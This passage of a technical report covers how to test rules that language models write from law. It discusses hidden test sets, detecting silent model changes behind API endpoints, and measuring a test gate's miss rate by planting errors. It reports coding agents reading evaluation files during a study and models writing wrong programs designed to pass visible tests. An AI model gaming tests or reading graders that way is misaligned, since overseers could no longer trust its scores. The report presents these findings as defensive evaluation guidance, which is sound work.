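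A program can also satisfy many relations and still be badly wrong. One that gave every taxpayer the same refund would satisfy all 16 relations for OpenTaxSolver. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example. Suppose the tax rate is 10% on the first $11,600 of income and 12% on the next band. Someone who earns $20,000 owes $2,168. A program that applies 12% to the whole amount calculates $2,400, but it still passes a test that checks only whether tax rises with income.

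They solve this by comparing rates of change. In one test, the tax rate is 12% up to $40,525 and 22% above it. Between incomes of $35,000 and $40,525, tax should rise by 12 cents for each extra dollar. Between $35,000 and $48,000, it should rise by almost 18 cents on average. A program that applies a flat rate gives the same figure for both ranges, so it fails.

The researchers had language models write tax programs and used the failed relations to guide repairs. They then scored the programs on separate cases taken from a hand-written reference program. The table shows the worst of ten attempts at the hardest task, which involved payments from pensions and retirement accounts.

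| Model | No relation tests | Direction of change | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 86% | 93% |

These models are old, and the reference program covers only one tax year. But the gains appeared on cases that were not used to guide the repairs, which is better evidence than a higher score on the relation tests.

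The crew rule shows why specific relations are worth writing. More flight hours or a licence should never turn an acceptance into a refusal, but rules A and B both satisfy those relations, so testing for them would miss both errors. A close reading of the exemptions gives two more specific relations that catch the errors. Once someone has 1,000 hours, changing their age shouldn't affect the answer, and rule A fails that test. For an unlicensed person aged 60 or over with fewer than 1,000 hours, switching from a non-orbital to an orbital mission should change the answer, and rule B fails that test.

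Relations are especially useful for finding conditions that nobody expected. The rule that exempted people from the Life in the UK test only between the ages of 65 and 74 passed all 56 cases in the standard suite. A tester could require that nobody over 65 loses the exemption by getting older, and check every age up to 110. The rule would fail at 75, even though the tester had not thought of an upper limit.

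Bae's study shows how a relation can depend on the tester's own reading of the law. He checked model-written rules against properties he had drawn from the law, and the check flagged the rule that gave the right status under the wrong provision. One round of repair removed the violation. But the property depended on his reading of the disputed provision, so if the other reading is correct, the repair introduced an error. Where the repair changed the outcome, the companies' statements supported the new rule 215 times and the old one 170 times.

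### How to run the gate

Two experts should write the expected answers separately, working from the source text without seeing the model's rules, and a third should settle their disagreements. Datla and colleagues used this arrangement to produce the human-written rules they compared with their model's output. The reviewers first practised on 30 items. Later, 5% of their assignments were items with an agreed answer, to check whether their standards were slipping. Agreement was 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule and 0.64 on the hazard it addressed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts may therefore agree that a passage contains a rule and still disagree about its details. An operator who can't afford two experts for every case can have the second expert answer only a random sample of cases.

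A language model can help check the answers. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) used a model to audit statements of how software should behave against the official release notes. It ran the audit twice, with neither run given the other's results, set the rule for resolving disagreements in advance, and labelled the result as an AI audit. For a legal gate, an expert should still make the final decision.

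The authoring model may see the source text, the list of available facts and the visible test cases. It should not see the hidden cases, the reference rule or the results for individual hidden cases. The operator has to hide the case itself, not just remove the expected answer from the failure report, because when the outcome is yes or no, a model told that its "yes" was wrong can infer the right answer.

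Telling an agent not to look at the evaluation files is weak protection if it can open them. Bae discarded his first round of results after he found the names of evaluation files in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, models given no law named the correct revenue limit every time. After he moved the work to separate folders, they named it 60% of the time. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes similar precautions. The researchers fixed the hidden set before the runs, stopped printing expected answers in failure reports, and scored the final programs themselves.

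The size of the hidden set depends on the error rate the operator wants to rule out and on how many versions may be tried against it. If the operator allows *k* versions and reports only whether the whole set passed, the number of random cases needed is

n ≥ ln(0.05/k) / ln(1 − e)

where *e* is the error rate. This keeps the chance of accepting any version with a higher error rate below 5%.

| Versions allowed | To rule out a 5% error rate | To rule out a 1% error rate |
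|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 cases | 299 cases |
| 5 | 90 cases | 459 cases |
| 20 | 117 cases | 597 cases |

Allowing 20 versions only doubles the number of cases needed, so limited blind retries are practical. These figures apply only to a random sample of real cases, but hidden cases that an expert picked can still reveal a rule that fits only the visible ones.

When dividing the suite, the operator should keep similar cases on the same side. If an expert has written twenty variations on one applicant, putting ten on each side lets the model see most of the hidden set in advance. Each exemption should still appear on both sides, in cases that differ in more than one detail. Drawing the two sets from different sources is better still. *Law And Order* (2026) had a model repair its tax programs using cases generated from OpenTaxSolver, then graded the results on 51 returns from a separate collection,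 so a program that had copied a mistake from OpenTaxSolver could fail.

A lower score on the hidden set doesn't prove that the model fitted its rule to the visible cases, because the hidden ones may be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026) controls for this by scoring a fixed reference design on both sets. On a building-design task, the agents' scores fell by 0.107 more than the reference's did, and about half of that difference was related to the size of the buildings. A legal team could make the same comparison using a rule written by a person who had seen neither set.

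A hidden case stops being hidden once the model receives its facts or its individual result, or a developer uses it to improve the model's instructions. The operator should then move the case to the visible set and have an expert write a replacement. The exposed case is still useful for catching a later version that breaks something, but passing it is weaker evidence that the model interpreted the law correctly. When an amendment changes the right answer, the operator should keep the old case in the suite with the dates for which it applies.

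The operator should also set a limit on attempts before starting, and keep every failed version. If a rule still fails at the limit, a person should read the clause, because it may be unclear or the expected answer may be stricter than the law. Some of the SWE-bench tests were also too strict.

Cases on which experts disagree need a separate record. It should give the provision, each reading and the answer it leads to, and the name of the person who chose between the readings, with the date and reason. The gate can enforce the chosen reading, but results should be reported under both, as the lawyer who reviewed Bae's study recommended. The choice may barely change the overall score even when it changes individual outcomes. In Bae's study, it changed the outcome for 78 companies, but the reference rule agreed with 89.1% of the companies' statements on one reading and 88.5% on the other.

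## Detecting a change in the model and judging its effect on the rules

Stored rules don't change when the model does, so an unannounced change in the model matters only when someone has it write the rules again. The operator then needs to find out whether the model has changed since it last wrote them, and whether the change makes wrong rules more likely to pass the tests.

### How often hosted models change

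Most operators use a language model through an *endpoint*, an address at which one provider serves one named model. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the same short request to 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. Their observations covered a total of 42.8 endpoint-years, so the rate was about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an operator who rewrote its rules after a year would have a 58% chance of using a changed model.

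The rate of change differed widely between providers. Endpoints at Fireworks changed 2.2 times a year, while 19 endpoints at OpenAI showed no change in a combined 6.9 years. By the reasoning behind the 3/n limit, the OpenAI result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.43 a year. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download these models, but their endpoints can still change because each hosting company decides how to run them. Anthropic was not among the ten providers.

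The count could be too low or too high. The researchers flagged only large, abrupt shifts, so they probably missed smaller ones, and they couldn't confirm most of the shifts they flagged. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. On one endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a harmless change in how the software splits up text.

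A later study by some of the same researchers, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), does include a confirmed case. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. At one of them, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. The company had recorded this in its public changelog, so it wasn't strictly silent drift, but a program that kept using the old name would have received the new model.

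A well-known 2023 finding is weaker evidence of drift than it looks because, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, the study compared explicitly different versions of GPT-4. It found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in three months. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites this drop and describes it as happening without a version change.

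### What a fixed version name covers

Providers reassign some model names to newer versions. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to the company's latest model, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to it in August 2026. Anthropic's older short names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, point to the most recent dated version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, since the 4.6 generation a name such as claude-opus-4-6 identifies one fixed version, and any updated version gets a new name. An authoring pipeline should use only fixed names, and the operator should record the name with each rule set.

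Even then, only the model's weights are fixed. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the code that picks each token) can change, and that a change in them is the most likely explanation if a stable model starts to behave differently. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) notes that system prompts, document retrieval, hardware and serving software can change too.

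Ristea and Mavroudis also measured how much the configuration behind a model name varies. Between March and May 2026, they sent 11,600 requests with the same prompt and settings to each of six OpenAI model names. They recorded the *system fingerprint* in the responses, a code that is supposed to identify the configuration that handled the request. Each of the four dated names returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of the responses to any name.

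Those numbers don't show that the models' behaviour varied as much. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the codes mean, and many of them may stand for servers that give nearly the same answers. OpenAI has also marked the fingerprint as deprecated, so an operator shouldn't base a check on it.

In August and September 2025, three faults in serving software degraded the answers of several Claude models. One sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* admits that the company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An authoring model that receives test feedback can recover in the same way, so the only visible sign of a fault may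 be a few extra rounds of revision.

The tools built around a model can also change. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its work had got worse. The company traced this to a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to write less. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, direct use of the models through the programming interface was unaffected. An operator whose authoring model runs inside a tool like this should record the tool's version too.

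Changes to the operator's own instructions may matter more than any of these. Simpson and colleagues rewrote their prompt to tell Claude Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption independently, which is good advice for the crew rule. The model's score on the spacecraft cases fell from 61 out of 68 to 44. It wrongly refused four applicants, down from seven, but wrongly accepted 20, up from none. The source text can also change while the model stays the same, if the pipeline fetches current guidance from a government website each time it runs.

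Providers eventually shut down fixed versions of their models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. The model gpt-5-2025-08-07 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. Developers can have a program check for shutdown dates, because OpenAI's API includes them in its list of models.

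Simpson and colleagues record which model version wrote each rule set and describe the authoring process as replayable, but it can be replayed only while the provider still serves that version in much the same way. An operator who needs to repeat the process years later would have to run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep the serving software, prompts and source texts. Without that setup, the operator can run the old and new models side by side only until the notice period ends.

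### The Aethis scores in March and April 2026

Simpson and colleagues repeated parts of their benchmark about six weeks after the first run. They give these scores for three leading models under unchanged names:

| Model | Cases | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Construction insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |

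The GPT-5.4 result highlighted in the paper's abstract is weak evidence that the model changed. The April suite included 16 new cases, and on the original 58 the score rose only from 56 to 58. If the model had not changed and two answers varied between runs, both would move in the same direction half the time. Sonnet's loss of two cases is equally easy to explain by chance.

The shift in Opus 4.6 is much harder to explain by luck. In March, it failed each of seven cases ten times out of ten. In April, it made only one mistake, so it got at least six of those seven right. If the model had a one-in-six chance of success on each attempt at a case, which is about the rate that makes luck most plausible, it would fail ten times in a row and then succeed in at least two of three runs only 1.2% of the time. At least six cases would have had to follow that pattern.

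Something changed between March and April, but it may not have been the model. Anthropic's policy is that the weights behind claude-opus-4-6 stay fixed, and the faults in Claude Code did not affect direct use. The remaining explanations are an unreported change in the serving software or a difference in the tests. Simpson and colleagues say the prompt and test software were the same in both months, but their published commands for the original benchmark and the April runs use different scripts.

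The team's own results show how easily a fault in test software can look like a change in the model. An early version of the paper gave GPT-5.3 a score of 27% on 11 insurance cases because the software had cut off some of the model's responses and counted them as errors. The corrected score was 64%. The team also withdrew a finding that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of the 11 cases right when set to a low level of reasoning. When they repeated the test in April, the model got all 11 right, and no saved script could reproduce the original result. They think a similar software fault is the most likely cause, though they can't rule out drift.

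These scores measure how well the models judge cases, so they don't show whether any of the models became better or worse at writing rules. An operator who wants to measure drift should save the exact prompt, settings and raw responses from every run to help trace later differences.

### Checking a model from outside

Two kinds of check can reveal that a model has changed using very few resources, but they don't show what changed. A third, slower kind directly examines the rules the model writes.

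**Log-probability tracking.** A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest few. These vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because other users' requests affect how the servers round numbers. Chauvin and colleagues deal with this by comparing averages:

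1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities. Repeat this several times.
2. Do the same later, and calculate each token's average log-probability in both periods. If a response omits a token, use the lowest value in that response.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens.
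4. Shuffle the responses between the two periods many times and recalculate. If very few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

For example, if three tokens' averages move by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the overall difference is 0.2. In the hourly monitoring, the researchers compared consecutive 24-hour periods and required a difference of more than 1.0, or a change in probabilities by a factor of about 2.7. The difference also had to be at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

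The method was tested for sensitivity on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. It scored 0.92 at telling altered from unaltered models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It reliably detected a single step of further training on one example, but was less reliable with LoRA, a common form of light retraining. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The main drawback is that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, returned the log-probabilities the method needs.

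**Inputs on which the model is nearly undecided.** The second method, B3IT, needs only the model's ordinary output. It relies on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable token. If the model's internal scores for two tokens differ by *d*, the odds between them at temperature *T* are

exp(d/T) to 1

When two tokens are exactly tied, each appears half the time at any temperature above zero. If a slight change to the model then moves their scores apart by 0.05, the favoured token appears 51% of the time at a temperature of 1, which is very hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the odds become about 148 to 1, and the other token almost never appears. An input that produces a near-tie is therefore a very sensitive detector at low temperature, whereas an input with one clearly favoured token is almost useless because the same token stays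 favoured after a small change.

The user finds such inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that don't always get the same first token. Chauvin and colleagues use five of these inputs and collect 50 responses to each as a reference. Each later check collects three new responses to each input and compares their mix of tokens with the reference.

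Three responses are too few to show whether any one input has lost its tie, because all three will match 25% of the time even if the tie is still perfect. But if the inputs behave independently and all five are still tied, all five will appear to have lost their ties only about 0.1% of the time. In their live monitoring, the researchers also required a change to last at least four days.

B3IT scored 0.90 on a similar set of altered models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. On the cheaper endpoints that the researchers monitored, they would average $0.52 a year. The best rival method that also used only ordinary output cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. But B3IT's user first has to find suitable inputs. A search of 131 endpoints found at least one suitable input on 78% of them. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the user couldn't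 see the first token.

**Repeated authoring tasks.** An operator can check whether the model is writing worse rules by giving it the same authoring tasks at intervals. Chishti and colleagues propose something similar for software, and neither method involves any law. In theirs, the user groups fixed tasks by the kind of harm a failure would cause, runs each task several times, and sets a minimum score for every group so that a gain in one can't offset a loss in another.

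For legal rules, the tasks could be a few clauses for which the operator already has a reference rule. The model writes each clause many times from the same source text and prompt, and software compares every draft with the reference, so the comparison needs no further expert time. The operator should score first drafts, before the model sees any test results, because revision can hide a decline in the model.

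Detecting a modest decline in draft quality takes many drafts. Suppose 10% of first drafts are normally wrong. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 20%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an operator needs about 200 drafts from each period. To notice a rise to 40%, about 32 from each period are enough. These figures assume that the drafts are independent. Forty drafts of one clause may show only that the model now interprets that clause differently.

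Small trials are easy to misread. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 programming tasks on seven Claude models, with three to five attempts at each. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. But if a model normally fails one attempt in five, there is a 22% chance that it will pass all five attempts one day and fail at least one of five the next, even if it hasn't changed. The researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know how many runs are enough or where to set the thresholds.

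### Why an alert and a wrong rule are different things

The lightweight checks can react to changes that make no practical difference to a rule. For example, new hardware can shift probabilities slightly without altering any condition in the model's drafts. An alert is therefore a reason to run the authoring tasks again before the next rewrite, but not to withdraw rule sets already in use.

A model can also get worse at writing rules without setting off an alert. The prompt "x" doesn't test how the model handles a forty-page statute, and a single output token can't reveal a change that appears only later in a long answer. A new safety classifier might interfere only with texts about immigration or weapons.

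Some faults affect only a fraction of requests. At the 0.8% rate of Anthropic's routing fault, a user who sent one request an hour would reach a wrong server about once every five days, and one odd response would barely change a daily average. An authoring session that made 50 separate requests would have a 33% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so one bad session could produce a whole rule set while the monitoring showed nothing unusual.

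These checks also miss changes on the operator's side, because they send their own fixed prompt straight to the model. Such changes include a new authoring prompt, a missing page of guidance or a different version of the software that manages revisions. Repeated authoring tasks can detect them if the tasks run through the same pipeline as real work.

The operator needs to know how the model behaves during the hours when it writes rules, so it makes sense to run the quick checks immediately before and after each authoring session and compare the results with those from the session that produced the last accepted version. Continuous monitoring is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and helps show when a change happened.

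### What a changed model does to the gate

If a share *w* of the candidate rule sets are wrong and the gate has a miss rate of *m*, then a share wm of all candidates are wrong and pass. Assuming that every correct candidate passes, the gate accepts another 1 − w. The false-pass share is therefore

wm / (wm + 1 − w)

and the gate rejects a share w(1 − m) of the candidates.

Suppose that 10% of candidate rule sets are wrong and the gate misses 20% of the wrong ones. It rejects 8% of all candidates, and 2.2% of the rule sets it accepts are wrong. Now suppose the model changes and still gets 10% wrong, but its mistakes fall mostly in places the tests don't cover, so the gate misses 80% of them. The gate now rejects only 2% of candidates, which makes the new model look better to someone who sees only the test results, but 8.2% of the rule sets it accepts are wrong.

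It may really be better, of course. The table compares that change with several others.

| Situation | Candidates wrong | Miss rate | Candidates rejected | Accepted rule sets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10% | 20% | 8% | 2.2% |
| Errors move to untested cases | 10% | 80% | 2% | 8.2% |
| More errors of the same kind | 20% | 20% | 16% | 4.8% |
| Fewer errors of the same kind | 2.5% | 20% | 2% | 0.5% |
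| Fewer errors, mostly in untested cases | 3% | 80% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The gate rejects exactly 2% of candidates in both the second and fourth rows, but the accepted rule sets are wrong sixteen times as often in the second row. The operator can't distinguish these situations by the rejection rate and needs an estimate of the miss rate for the new model's errors. Getting that estimate requires a trial in which successive models rewrite the same rules.

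The last row shows that a much better model can leave the operator no safer. The new model produces fewer than a third as many wrong candidates as the old one, but most of them pass the tests, so the false-pass share is slightly higher than before. The more the model improves, the further the miss rate has to rise to cancel the benefit. If the new model halves the share of wrong candidates from 10% to 5%, the accepted rules improve unless the miss rate rises above 42%.

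The miss rate could plausibly rise because test suites tend to reflect the mistakes people have already seen. Simpson and colleagues wrote their hardest spacecraft cases after watching models fail. In March, all the models' errors on the main benchmark were wrongful refusals. When the team wrote 20 new insurance cases in April, three of the four model configurations they tried wrongly accepted the same claim. A suite made up mostly of people who should qualify is much better at catching rules that are too strict than rules that are too generous. If a new model tends to write rules that are too generous, more of its wrong rules will pass.

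The rejection rate is also noisy in small samples. If an operator rewrites 50 rule sets and the true rejection rate is still 8%, there is an 8% chance of seeing at most one rejection, so a fall from four rejections to one is weak evidence that anything has changed. Revision makes the rate even less informative, because a candidate that fails at first and passes on the third attempt may not be recorded as a rejection. The operator should include those failed drafts in the count, and treat an unexplained drop in failures as seriously as a rise.

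Every rewrite exposes the operator to these risks, so it helps to rewrite less. Suppose an amendment affects two out of 50 clauses that the operator stores as separate rule sets. If the false-pass share is 8.2%, having the model rewrite all 50 will introduce about four wrong ones on average, some of them replacing rules that were right. Rewriting only the two affected clauses will introduce about 0.16. The operator still has to check that the amendment doesn't change the meaning of the other 48, for example by redefining a term they use. The operator should also compare each new rule with the one it replaces.

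## Measuring a test gate's miss rate with planted errors

An operator can estimate how many wrong rule sets a gate accepts by making some wrong ones on purpose and counting how many pass. Software testers have used this technique, *mutation testing*, since the 1970s. It is needed because the share of drafts that a gate rejects doesn't show how many wrong ones it accepts.

### How to plant errors in a rule

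The operator starts from a reference rule and follows these steps:

1. Copy the rule and make one small mistake in the copy.
2. Check whether the mistake changes the answer for any possible case. If it doesn't, discard the copy.
3. Run the test suite on the copy. The planted error is *caught* if any test fails, and it *survives* if every test passes.
4. Repeat this for each kind of mistake in each place where it could occur.
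5. Divide the number of survivors by the number of errors that weren't discarded. The result is an estimate of the miss rate.

Errors planted in legal rules should be mistakes that somebody might really make, such as a shifted threshold, "and" in place of "or", a dropped exception, an added condition, an exception attached to the wrong clause, or an amount that was right until the law changed. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which tests how well coding agents write test suites, requires each planted error to be a rule that a person re-implementing the specification could plausibly get wrong. It forbids errors that depend on the values in a particular test.

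The second step is hard for ordinary software because no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike. That is why Charoosaei and colleagues relied on model-written tests to tell the versions apart. Simple legal rules allow a definite answer. The operator gives a solver the formula

(reference rule) XOR (changed rule)

and asks for a case that makes it true. If no such case exists, the change has no effect. Otherwise the solver returns a case that the changed rule gets wrong.

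An operator who has no reference rule can plant errors in the accepted rule set instead, but can't plant one by removing an exception that the authoring model already left out.

In *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024), Laaber, Ali and colleagues used mutation testing on 113 rules that the Cancer Registry of Norway applies to patient records. They planted each of eight kinds of error wherever it would fit, for a total of 2,279 errors. The best automatically generated test suites caught 96% to 100% of them. However, most of the eight kinds reverse something, for example by changing "greater than" to "at most", and Kuhn's work suggests reversals are the easiest errors to catch. None of the eight removes a condition or moves a numerical threshold, apart from shifting dates.

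*CUTECat* (2024) describes a solver-based tool for Catala, a programming language designed for legislation. Its developers planted 20 errors in the French housing-benefit rules by removing exceptions, duplicating them or negating conditions. The tool found a problem case for all 20, in about half a second on average, without needing expected answers. But it looks for cases in which no rule applies or two rules conflict, so it would miss an error that produces a clear but wrong answer, as most of the errors in the next example do.

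### Ten planted errors in the crew rule

The crew rule accepts a person with 500 flight hours and a licence, a person aged 60 or over on a non-orbital mission, or a veteran with 1,000 hours. Suppose its six tests use 300, 700 and 1,200 flight hours, one value for each of the three bands, and ages 40 and 65. The table shows what happens to ten planted errors.

| | Kind of error | What the changed rule does | Wrong for | Caught by |
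|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shifted threshold | Requires 1,100 hours for veterans | Some people with 1,000–1,099 hours | No test |
| 2 | Outdated amount | Requires 400 hours with a licence, as an earlier Act might have done | Some people with 400–499 hours | No test |
| 3 | "Or" for "and" | Accepts 500 hours or a licence | 6 of 24 kinds of case | Tests 1, 3, 5 |
| 4 | "And" for "or" | Requires people to meet both exemptions at once | 6 of 24 | Tests 4, 6 |
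| 5 | Dropped exception | Has no exemption for veterans | 3 of 24 | Test 6 |
| 6 | Dropped limit (rule B) | Exempts over-60s on orbital missions too | 3 of 24 | Test 5 |
| 7 | Added condition (rule A) | Exempts veterans only if they are 60 or over | 2 of 24 | No test |
| 8 | Added condition | Exempts over-60s only if they have 500 hours | 2 of 24 | No test |
| 9 | Limit on the wrong clause | Applies the orbital limit to veterans instead of over-60s | 4 of 24 | Test 5 |
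| 10 | Added condition | Ends the licensed route at 999 hours | Nobody | Discarded |

Error 10 doesn't change any results because everyone with 1,000 hours qualifies as a veteran anyway. The suite catches five of the other nine errors and misses four, an estimated miss rate of 44%. It has full MC/DC coverage but misses both of the added conditions that change results and both of the wrong amounts.

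Each surviving error suggests a new test. For error 8, the solver might return an unlicensed 65-year-old with 300 hours on a non-orbital mission. An expert reads the Act and decides that this person should qualify. The expert has to decide even when the reference rule already gives an answer, because the case might reveal a mistake in that rule or an ambiguity in the law.

Three new tests catch all four surviving errors. An unlicensed 40-year-old with exactly 1,000 hours exposes errors 1 and 7, a licensed 40-year-old with 499 hours exposes error 2, and the 65-year-old exposes error 8. Solvers often choose awkward values, so *CUTECat* sets its solver to favor round hundreds for sums of money. The solver found such values for 87% of 17,435 housing-benefit cases, which makes those cases easier for a lawyer to work out by hand.

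The nine tests now catch every planted error, but their miss rate for other errors may still be high. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) gives the same warning about software that controls what AI agents may do. Its tests caught all the planted faults that could have an effect. But when the researchers changed the source code in other ways, one component could drop the record of who had authorised an action without failing a test.

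Two mistakes by a language model show the same problem in the crew rule. In March 2026, Simpson and colleagues found that in all three runs, Claude Opus 4.6 refused both a licensed 60-year-old with 999 hours and an unlicensed 22-year-old with 1,001 hours for an orbital mission. A rule that refused either kind of person but was otherwise correct would pass all nine tests. An operator who uses planted errors to improve a suite therefore needs a separate batch of them to measure it.

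### How to read the score

Suppose a suite catches 54 of 60 planted errors, or 90%. The 95% interval for its detection rate is about 80% to 95%, so its miss rate for such errors is probably 5% to 20%. If 10% of the authoring model's drafts are wrong, between 0.6% and 2.2% of the accepted rule sets would be wrong.

The interval assumes that the 60 errors are independent, but they may not be. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, analysed almost 15 million planted errors at Google and found that tests usually catch either all or none of the errors in the same line of code. If a legal team plants six errors in each of ten conditions, and the suite catches either all six or none in each condition, the team has only ten independent results. If the suite catches the errors in nine of the ten conditions, the interval for its catch rate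 is about 60% to 98%. Planting one error in each of many clauses is better than planting many in a few.

Planted errors that have no effect on any case also distort the score. If four of the six survivors are of this kind, the suite caught 54 of 56 real errors, or 96%. Every survivor is worth checking, even if a person has to read the rule when the solver can't decide.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

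A miss rate measured this way is useful only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the ones a model makes. Evidence from ordinary software is mixed on whether planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones.

*Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarises some earlier research. The first comparison, by Daran and Thévenod-Fosse, found that planted and real faults caused quite similar errors and failures. A later one found that faults planted by hand can make a test suite look worse than it is. A lawyer who plants overly subtle errors could likewise make the test gate look worse than it is.

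Petrović and colleagues studied high-priority faults that Google's developers had already fixed. They found evidence that mutation testing would have reported a surviving planted error in the change that introduced the fault. The tests that developers later added with the fix also catch that planted error, so a test written for it at the time might have prevented the real fault.

That is good evidence for using planted errors that survive the tests to find gaps, but it doesn't show that a suite that catches 90% of planted errors also catches 90% of real ones. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites a large study by Papadakis and colleagues in which the correlation between catching planted errors and catching real ones was weak after controlling for suite size. Larger suites tend to catch more errors of both kinds, which can make planted errors seem more informative than they are.

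### Errors that language models write

Researchers now use language models to write more realistic errors. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, collected 130,000 real bugs with their fixes. For each piece of code, their system finds similar bugs and shows them to a model as examples. In one case, a past bug confused rows with columns in a chart, and the model planted the same error in a different function. A legal team could do something similar with a file of corrected rules.

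They tested the method on 1,991 real Java bugs. For 92.6% of them, tests that expose the real bug also caught errors that the model had planted. The best earlier method managed 57.9%. They also measured how closely each planted error resembled the real bug:

similarity = (tests that fail on both) / √(tests that fail on the planted error × tests that fail on the real bug)

If four tests fail on the planted error, and one of those is the only test that fails on the real bug, the similarity is 1/√4, or 50%. The average similarity was only 38%. A large batch usually contained something close to the real bug, but a typical planted error was not a good stand-in for it. Such a batch is therefore better for finding gaps in a test suite than for estimating its miss rate.

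Meta has used planted errors mainly to find gaps in its tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a concern stated in plain language, in this case privacy, and has a model write faults of that kind. From 10,795 classes (units of code) in the company's apps, the system produced 9,095 faulty versions that still passed the existing tests. It then wrote 571 tests to catch such faults. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and judged 36% relevant to privacy. Nearly half of the 571 ran no lines that the existing tests didn't already run, so a team that cared only about line coverage would have discarded them.

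Many of the planted faults had no effect, and a quarter were trivially identical to the original code. A model asked to identify the faults with no effect found only 47% of them, and 21% of those it flagged did have an effect. Simple preprocessing raised the share it found to 96% and cut the false alarms to 5%. Operators of a legal gate can usually avoid this problem by using a solver.

A second system at Meta plants errors that are specific to a code change. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model inferred what a change was meant to do and listed the ways it could go wrong. It planted each of those mistakes in the old code and wrote tests to catch them. The system then ran the tests on the new code. The team contacted engineers about 41 suspicious results, of which 8 were real bugs and 4 would have caused serious failures. Engineers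 needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

The same approach suits an amendment to a law. Before the authoring model rewrites the rules, a second model could list likely misreadings of the amendment, such as applying a new exception to the wrong group. The operator would plant those misreadings, and an expert would supply the answers for any new tests based on them.

The measured miss rate depends heavily on whether the model planting the errors can see the tests. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, asked five models to write subtle errors in the solutions to 542 short programming problems. Each problem came with a few basic tests and a much larger suite for checking the result. The table shows how many errors passed the basic tests but failed the larger suite.

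| How the errors were made | HumanEval (7.7 basic tests on average) | MBPP (3 basic tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Model that saw the basic tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Model that didn't see them | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Traditional rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

Errors written to pass the tests shouldn't be used to measure a miss rate, because they would make almost any small suite's miss rate look very high. They are very useful for finding gaps, though, and Yu and colleagues used plausible wrong patches this way to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench.

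The result is also a reason to be careful about showing test cases to an authoring model. These models had one attempt each and couldn't run the tests, but they still wrote wrong programs that passed most of the time. However, they were trying to write wrong programs that would pass, which an authoring model normally isn't.

### What happens when the authoring model changes

A miss rate measured with planted errors depends on the mix of errors. For each kind of error, the operator can multiply its share of the model's mistakes by the gate's miss rate for that kind, then add the results:

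overall miss rate = sum of (share of mistakes × miss rate) over all kinds

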